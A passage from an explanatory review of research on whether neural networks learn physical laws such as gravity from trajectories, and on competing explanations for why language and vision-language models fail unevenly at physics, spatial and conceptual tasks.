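new v = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

where Δt is the time step. If ω is 1 and the step is a quarter of a cycle, a mass released from rest at x = 1 arrives at x = 0, which is exactly right. A rival method, the Taylor expansion, adds up powers of the time step. Stopped after the third power, it would put the mass at −0.23.

Each method needs its own intermediate numbers, so the researchers looked for those numbers in the network's internal activity. They tested whether a simple formula could extract them from the activity, whether better models encoded them better, and whether they accounted for most of the activity. The matrix exponential did best on all three tests. Its numbers explained up to 78% of the variation in activity, compared with 53% for the Taylor expansion and 42% for the third method.

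The strongest evidence came from replacing part of the network's activity with activity rebuilt from the matrix exponential alone. After this change, 18 of the 25 models still predicted better than a guess. When the researchers rebuilt the activity for a different time step, the predictions changed as though the data had that time step. This shows that the network used the matrix exponential's values, which reading them from its activity could not show.

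The evidence was much weaker for springs with damping, and Kantamneni and colleagues warn against generalising. The task was also easier than predicting orbits. The transformers received velocities directly, and one multiplication gives the exact next state of an undamped spring. Gravity changes with distance, and orbits have no such shortcut.

### Changes that brought out the force

In February 2026 Liu, who had worked on the spring study, and new colleagues revisited why the orbit model had failed. Their paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of the failure to the 7,000 bins. A transformer starts training with a random list of numbers for each token, so two neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The model has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

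The trained orbit model had learned each bin's position only roughly. When the researchers tried to read these positions from the model, the fit had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate r, which it needs to calculate the force.

One remedy is to use fewer bins. Another is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They largely fixed the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, and the new models then predicted orbits better than models with bins.

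But they still worked more like Kepler than Newton. With 100 past positions available, a model's activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. The force became clear only when the researchers cut the model's view to the last two positions:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

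Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough to apply a force:

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

In the researchers' units, GM is 1 and the time step is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line, its next position would be (1.020, 0.199). Gravity accelerates it towards the sun at 1 unit, which takes 0.2² = 0.04 off the first coordinate and gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

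So a general-purpose transformer can learn to represent the force without being given the formula. This is a real answer to the orbit study, but the researchers made the problem easier. Every sun in their data had the same mass and sat at the origin, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original data the suns' masses varied tenfold, and two positions would not have been enough to predict the next. With a sun twice as heavy, the planet in the example could pass through the same two points and then fall inwards by 0.08 instead of 0.04. The researchers also read the force off the network rather than fine-tuning it and recovering a formula.

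Models given 100 positions made better long forecasts than models given fewer, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Training for accurate prediction therefore favoured the ellipse, and the researchers got models to use the force instead by giving them fewer positions.

A later paper, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026), kept the 7,000 bins but also trained the model to output each planet's angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. This improved the model's forecasts, even though it did not use the extra output to make them. However, the researchers calculated the angular momentum from known physics, so they supplied part of what the original model was supposed to discover. They also warn that a better estimate of a physical quantity does not necessarily improve long forecasts.

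Another option is to vary the law in the training data. Every orbit in these studies obeyed the same law of gravity, so the models never had to separate the law from the shapes it produces. *FoLaSim* (2026), a study of models that predict how mechanisms move, reports that varying the law during training made predictions more sensitive to it. Four video models without such training failed to adjust when the law changed.

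Video models can also fail for the same reason the bins caused trouble. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), five of six pretrained video models reproduced all three tiers of physical laws tested when given two seconds of earlier motion. This suggests that impossible motion in a generated video may come from a wrong starting state rather than a missing law.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

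Reading a quantity off a network shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it to make predictions. Liao and Cao (2026) showed this in *The Objective Decides* by training a network to predict a pendulum's next state. They could read the pendulum's energy perfectly from the network's internal activity, but when they overwrote the energy with the value from a different swing, the prediction hardly changed.

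Next they trained a new output on the same activity to give the highest point of the swing, which depends directly on the energy. Overwriting the energy then changed the answer almost exactly as it should. On a simulated Kepler orbit, the energy could again be read from the activity and had no effect on the predicted next position, but its effect on the new output was weaker than it had been for the swing.

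This makes physical sense because a pendulum's angle and velocity already determine what it does next, so a network that has both doesn't need the energy. But the next position in an orbit depends on the force, and a model given only two positions has few other ways to be accurate. The finding is therefore a reason to test the orbit models by intervention, as in the spring study, rather than assume that they don't use the force. Liao and Cao point out that overwriting can also miss a quantity that the network stores in several places.

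### Language models that have read the law

A large language model's training text includes Newton's law of gravity many times, so the model doesn't have to discover the law from a list of positions. Vafa and colleagues gave a version of the force task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but called the forces only "outcomes".

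The task is easy for a solver who guesses what the outcomes are. In the sample prompt, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. There r² is about 728.3. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 656.5. The inverse-square law gives

2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3/656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

and no masses are needed, because they do not change along the orbit.

Most of the models' predictions were poor. An earlier version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* lists formulas recovered from these predictions, with the force proportional to m₁ for o3 and Gemini and to 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. The formulas are weaker evidence than they seem, because there were only five solar systems, and the force differed more than tenfold between them but by only about a tenth within the first system. A formula that contains only a mass can match five different levels of force and leave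 out the small changes along each orbit. The experiment was small, and all three models date from the first half of 2025.

The models could have written down the law of gravity if asked, but they may not have recognised that a column of unnamed numbers followed it. The result therefore does not show that they didn't know the law. Giving current models the same prompt with "force" in place of "outcome" would help distinguish not knowing the law from not recognising it in the data.

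The small orbit model's failure is even weaker evidence of what language models know. That model learned only from positions, in a format that hid which ones were close together, and it had to answer immediately. A language model can write out the formula, calculate r² as a separate step and run a program. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations, which it could hardly have done without applying known laws to new cases.

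The caution about evidence does carry over, because any model trained to predict can be accurate by fitting a curve instead of using a law. Signs of physics inside a network call for the same caution. *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that when language models continue a series of measurements from a physical system, some of their internal activity correlates with the system's energy. Given the pendulum experiment, this correlation is not enough to show that the energy helps produce the prediction.

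Altered laws test language models more fairly because the models can't recall the answer. One benchmark changes gravity so that the force is proportional to 1/r^1.5, which means doubling the distance divides it by about 2.8 instead of 4. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) has an agent run experiments in a simulated world with a hidden force law, then scores both its predictions and its explanation, so a good curve fit alone isn't enough for a full score.

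Results on such tasks are still weak. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) found that models reproduce known laws from memory but struggle to find new ones. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), twelve models could move objects and build tools in worlds with altered physics, but were given no task and no hint that the physics had changed. Only one discovered any of the altered laws. Discovering a law this way is harder than applying one, because the model must first notice that something needs explaining.

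## Proposed explanations for uneven competence

The small orbit models learned whatever helped them predict the next position, and they could do that without the law of gravity. Some explanations likewise attribute language models' odd errors to training. Others attribute them to the way models handle images, people's expectations, or how test makers choose questions.

### Practice on checkable answers

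The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that developers can improve models' mathematics and coding directly through reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. He says models have gained less in writing and consulting, which have no equally clear measure (*LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, The Decoder, April 2026).

The argument goes back to Karpathy's earlier essay *Verifiability*, which lists what a model needs to practise a task: fresh starts, many attempts, and an automatic reward for each one. Skills that can't be practised this way have to improve through imitation or as a by-product of other training. Karpathy expects this to slow progress on tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, summarises a later talk that applied the idea to the car wash question.

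The essay contains no data, and its explanation doesn't easily fit the car wash question. The answer is one of two words, so a program could check it as easily as a sum. The explanation must therefore also assume that developers had built many training tasks in mathematics and few about errands. This is plausible, but outsiders can't see what the training contained, and almost any failure can be explained afterwards as a lack of practice.

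*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) comes closer to a test. The task is to count the cubes of each colour in an object built from 10 to 15 cubes and shown from two sides. A program can generate and mark endless examples, so the task meets all of Karpathy's conditions. Thirty volunteers tried one object each, and 93.3% of them got every count right. The best of 16 models scored 7.2%. Fine-tuning one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, on 800 examples raised its score from 3.0% to 68.6%.

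Practice can make a large difference, at least when it consists of fine-tuning on examples. But the low scores before fine-tuning show that a model can do badly at a task that is easy to check if nobody has trained it on that task.

The evidence is mixed on how far practice carries over to other tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared 17 models on 13 sets of spatial questions and found that models trained for reasoning often did worse than the models they were built from. However, fine-tuning one Qwen model on physics solutions also made it better at contest mathematics.

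### The pull of common text

An older explanation attributes uneven competence to pre-training. According to *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a system that has learned to predict internet text will be sensitive to how probable a text is, even in tasks where that should not matter. It should do better when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the question is probable text.

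In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, STAY becomes FGNL. These ciphers make a good test because decoding is mechanical, and a solver who can do it should succeed whatever the message says. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on shift ciphers. It decoded 92% of the most probable messages but only 47% of the least probable.

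The same explanation predicts that models will have trouble with rare tasks. Earlier models did much better with ciphers that shift letters by 13 places, which are common online, than with ciphers that shift them by 12, which are rare. On the standard tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time, though it used far more tokens for the second version. A gap reappeared on harder tasks. Given lists of words that all began with the letter i, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse order.

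Training for reasoning had therefore weakened the effect but not removed it. However, o1-preview dates from September 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models.

In physics, this explanation fits the prior-driven errors, such as Kimi K3 deriving the right charge and then rescaling it to the usual form. It also predicts the direction of errors, so researchers can test it by writing down the tempting answer beforehand. Ran and colleagues did that with the problem of two balls on the rotating Earth, and most attempts gave the predicted wrong answer.

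The same study found no clear drop in scores when the numbers in problems changed, although textbook numbers are presumably more common than altered ones. This is weak evidence against the explanation because the models wrote programs that produced the numbers. A fairer test would have models write out the answers themselves, using matched problems whose answers are equally hard to derive but differ in how often they appear in print.

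### Concepts that a model can define but not apply

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a well-chosen question will expose this. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it can answer those questions correctly and still lack the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name.

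Concept inventories depend on the same assumption.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to recognise examples of each concept, write new ones, and edit a text so that it did or did not fit. Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% each of the writing and editing tasks. The published failure rate for recognition is 55%, but the researchers doubled the actual error rate, which was a little over a quarter, so that random guessing would score 100%. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that they did not.

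A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, criticises the doubling but overcorrects by halving all three figures. Its better objection is that the study has no human comparison group, and that students also memorise definitions they cannot use. Physics teachers have seen students do this with Newton's third law.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models' answers were consistent. A model wrote an example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o's answers conflicted 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (the paper reports double these rates). This suggests that the problem shrinks with reasoning.

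A second check suggests the opposite. Models wrote questions, answered them, and then graded their own answers. The grades conflicted with the answers 33% of the time for o3-mini and 25% for R1, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, which had much less reasoning training. Some of these conflicts come from bad grading. In the published example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not agree with its own answer. The researchers count this as a misunderstanding too, but grading badly is a different fault from being unable to use a concept.

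The study did not include physics, and all its models are old, but its prediction matches GPT-4's success with the teddy bear and failure with the bouncing ball.

### Spatial relations lost between the image and the answer

If the layout of a picture never reaches the part of a model that does the reasoning, more reasoning cannot recover it. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this loss partly to visual encoders, most of which learned to capture an image's overall meaning, which does not require exact positions, and partly to the connection between the encoder and the language model, which degrades the position information further. The drone error fits this explanation, since it barely improved when GPT-5.2 reasoned for longer.

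Newer experiments suggest that models receive much of the information but don't use it. In *Sophon*, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026) drew one blue and one red cloud of points that differed only by a shift, a rotation or a change of size. The pictures contain no objects or scenery, so a model can't guess from where things usually appear. Small open models scored 47% to 52%, about the same as guessing. One answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 rotation questions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 77% to 83%, and untrained people scored 84% to 94%.

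The researchers then trained probes, simple programs that read a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered the direction of the change with 83% to 85% accuracy from the encoders and 80% to 86% from the last layer of the language models. The encoders did lose some information about rotations, which the probes read correctly only 57% to 78% of the time, compared with almost perfect accuracy for shifts and changes of size.

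Fine-tuning brought the small models up to the level of the frontier models, but training only on square grids did not improve their answers to questions about circular grids.

The coloured cubes gave a similar result. A probe recovered all the colour counts for 65.0% of objects from the input to Qwen3.5-27B's language model, while the model itself got 3.0% right. The comparison favours the probe, which had been trained on 800 such objects. After training on the same number of examples, the model got 68.6% right. The input therefore contained the colour counts, but the model had not learned to report them before this training.

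*Grid2Matrix* (2026) found the same pattern when models copied large grids, and *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) cites several other studies in which models encoded spatial properties without using them in their answers. The difficulty extends beyond spatial tasks. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) presented the same mathematics problems as text and as pictures of text, and every model did worse on the pictures, even though the models could copy the words accurately.

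Written reasoning can make such errors worse. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, Zhang (2026) gave models pictures of overlapping shapes and asked which shape was in front. Zhang then kept a model's written reasoning, without its conclusion, and swapped the picture for a matching one with the order reversed. A model that still relied on the picture should have changed its answer.

Zhang scored models on whether their answers follow the picture, with 100 meaning they always do. Seven open models scored up to 76.5 when they answered directly, but only 2.0 to 8.9 once written reasoning was in place. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered less than one percentage point of accuracy.

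Zhang also examined 3,014 cases in which a model's direct answer was right but its answer after reasoning was wrong. In 57% of them, the model had written something false about the picture. In another 24%, it had written a true statement and then chosen the wrong option. For example, when asked whether the square is behind the circle, a model might correctly write that the circle is in front of the square and then answer "no".

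When a swapped picture contradicted what a model had correctly written about the original, the strongest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) followed the new picture. Qwen3.8-Max, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and HY4, which Zhang ran with reasoning off, followed their earlier text. Reasoning can therefore repair a misreading in some models, but only if they read the picture more accurately the second time.

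An explanation based on images is also limited, because it does not apply to the car wash question, which has no picture, or to the audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, which left out every question that needed one.

### Expectations borrowed from people

An error looks odd only to someone who expected a correct answer. In people, physics skills tend to develop together, so a few good answers are a fair guide to the rest. In 1981, Chi and colleagues asked eight beginners and eight graduate students to sort 24 mechanics problems into groups. *Categorization of problems to assess and improve proficiency as teachers and learners* (2016) recounts that the beginners sorted by what each problem described, and the graduate students by the principle that solves it. A beginner might put all the inclined planes together, while an expert would group problems that need conservation of energy. However, *Assessing Expertise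 in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016) found that more advanced beginners used both kinds of group.

Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, gave GPT-5 Thinking a similar task with 60 problems from two old final exams, and it grouped them by method of solution. It also solved a problem about a woman standing on scales in a rising lift the way an expert would. If the cable's tension is T, her mass is m and the total mass is M, the lift accelerates at T/M − g, so the scales read

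m(g + T/M − g) = mT/M

Because g cancels, the same tension would give the same reading on the Moon. A solver who puts in numbers straight away will probably not notice this.

GPT-5 scored 27 and 25 out of 30 on the two exams, and its errors clustered on circuit diagrams and on light rays that students were supposed to draw with a ruler. A person who worked in the way described above should find these parts of a first-year exam easy too.

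People apply their expectations of other people to machines even when they shouldn't. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used 414 school mathematics problems on which ChatGPT's accuracy had no relation to how hard people found them. Participants still predicted that ChatGPT would do worse on the problems people find hard, though difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected their predictions of another person's results. A failure on an easy problem also lowered their opinion of ChatGPT more than a failure on a hard one.

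In a further experiment, participants assigned tasks to either an AI or a human, and the AI was better only at tasks people find hard. The share of participants who ended up using the AI for everything was 34% when it had a name and a human-like manner, and 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements of how a model's answer to one question changed people's expectations about another. They used these to estimate how well people could predict the performance of eight models. GPT-4 did best when mistakes mattered little, but came last when users needed to be 99% sure of an answer, because its successes led people to trust it too much. The gap in the second case was small: GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the top model 0.392, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Belief Updating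 and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people carry their estimate of an AI's accuracy from one kind of task to the next.

Surprise does not always affect what people do, however. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people a tool that drew diagrams and made mistakes on either the simple ones or the complex ones. Participants then bid to use it. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of errors mattered more, with bids falling from 27 cents after one error in ten to 21 cents after five.

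These findings concern the people observing the errors, so they are compatible with any account of how the errors arise. They can explain why a misread circuit diagram seems strange coming from a model that sorts problems like an expert, but not why GPT-5.2 got the drone question wrong 30 times in a row.

### Questions kept because models fail them

Test makers want questions that are difficult for current models, so they often discard the ones that models solve. This can make failures look more common and longer-lasting than they are.

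Suppose a model attempts 1,000 questions. It always misses 20 of them and has a 95% chance of getting each of the others right. On one attempt it will miss the 20 and about 49 more. A test maker who keeps only those 69 has a test on which the model scored zero. If the same model tries them again, it will solve about two thirds of them without having improved. That is still far below the 93% it would get on the full set.

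Selecting questions that models fail also tends to keep defective ones, because a model that answers correctly will always fail a question whose reference solution is wrong. This may partly explain why so few of the rejected answers in the Yale audit were the model's own errors.

Researchers also choose which results to emphasise. Of the 13 tasks in its benchmark, the cube-counting task had the largest gap between people and models. People averaged 70.0% across all 13 tasks and the strongest model averaged 51.5%, but the best models clearly beat people on two of them.

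The public picture of AI is also selective. According to The Decoder, Karpathy also argued that many people judge AI by silly mistakes from free, outdated products. Willison (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT's voice mode, which ran on a model from the time of GPT-4o. Some of the popular videos of chatbots failing, perhaps including the ones with the pen, may show similarly old models. Kortemeyer describes a similar mistake among teachers. Each time they said AI could not do something, such as calculate reliably or read graphs, "the limitation vanished within months".

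The evidence for selection is indirect, since none of these studies compared a filtered test with the full set of questions it came from. Selection also cannot explain every repeated failure. Researchers wrote the relative-motion test for students, and a program generated the point clouds and coloured cubes without regard to which items models would miss.

### Where the explanations predict different results

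Karpathy's explanation and the pull of common text can both be true, because developers first train a model on text and then reward it for correct answers. Their predictions differ for tasks that are rare in text but easy to check. Under Karpathy's explanation, enough practice should make these tasks easy, whereas the pull of common text should keep them harder than familiar ones. The results for o1 fell between the two, since it did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones unless the tasks were difficult, but still did much worse on improbable messages than on probable ones.

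Potemkin understanding and poor use of images can look the same in a model's answers. When 12 open models named the most common colours in the cube objects, their answers matched their own counts only 21.6% of the time. From this result alone, a reader might conclude that the models could not apply the idea of "most common".

Describing the picture in words helps distinguish the two explanations, because a model that lacks the concept should gain little from the description. When given its own counts as text, the fine-tuned Qwen model named the most common colours with 74.2% accuracy, up from 35.0%. On objects where those counts were correct, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 99.4%. The model had the concept but did not use the information it could extract from the picture.

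Repeated wrong answers are harder to interpret. If common text pulls a model towards familiar answers, its wrong answers should agree on something familiar, but a model that misreads a picture can also repeat the same wrong answer. For example, the slanted line is enough to explain GPT-5.2's repeated answer to the drone question. Agreement therefore supports the pull of common text only when researchers have specified the tempting answer in advance and ruled out a misreading.
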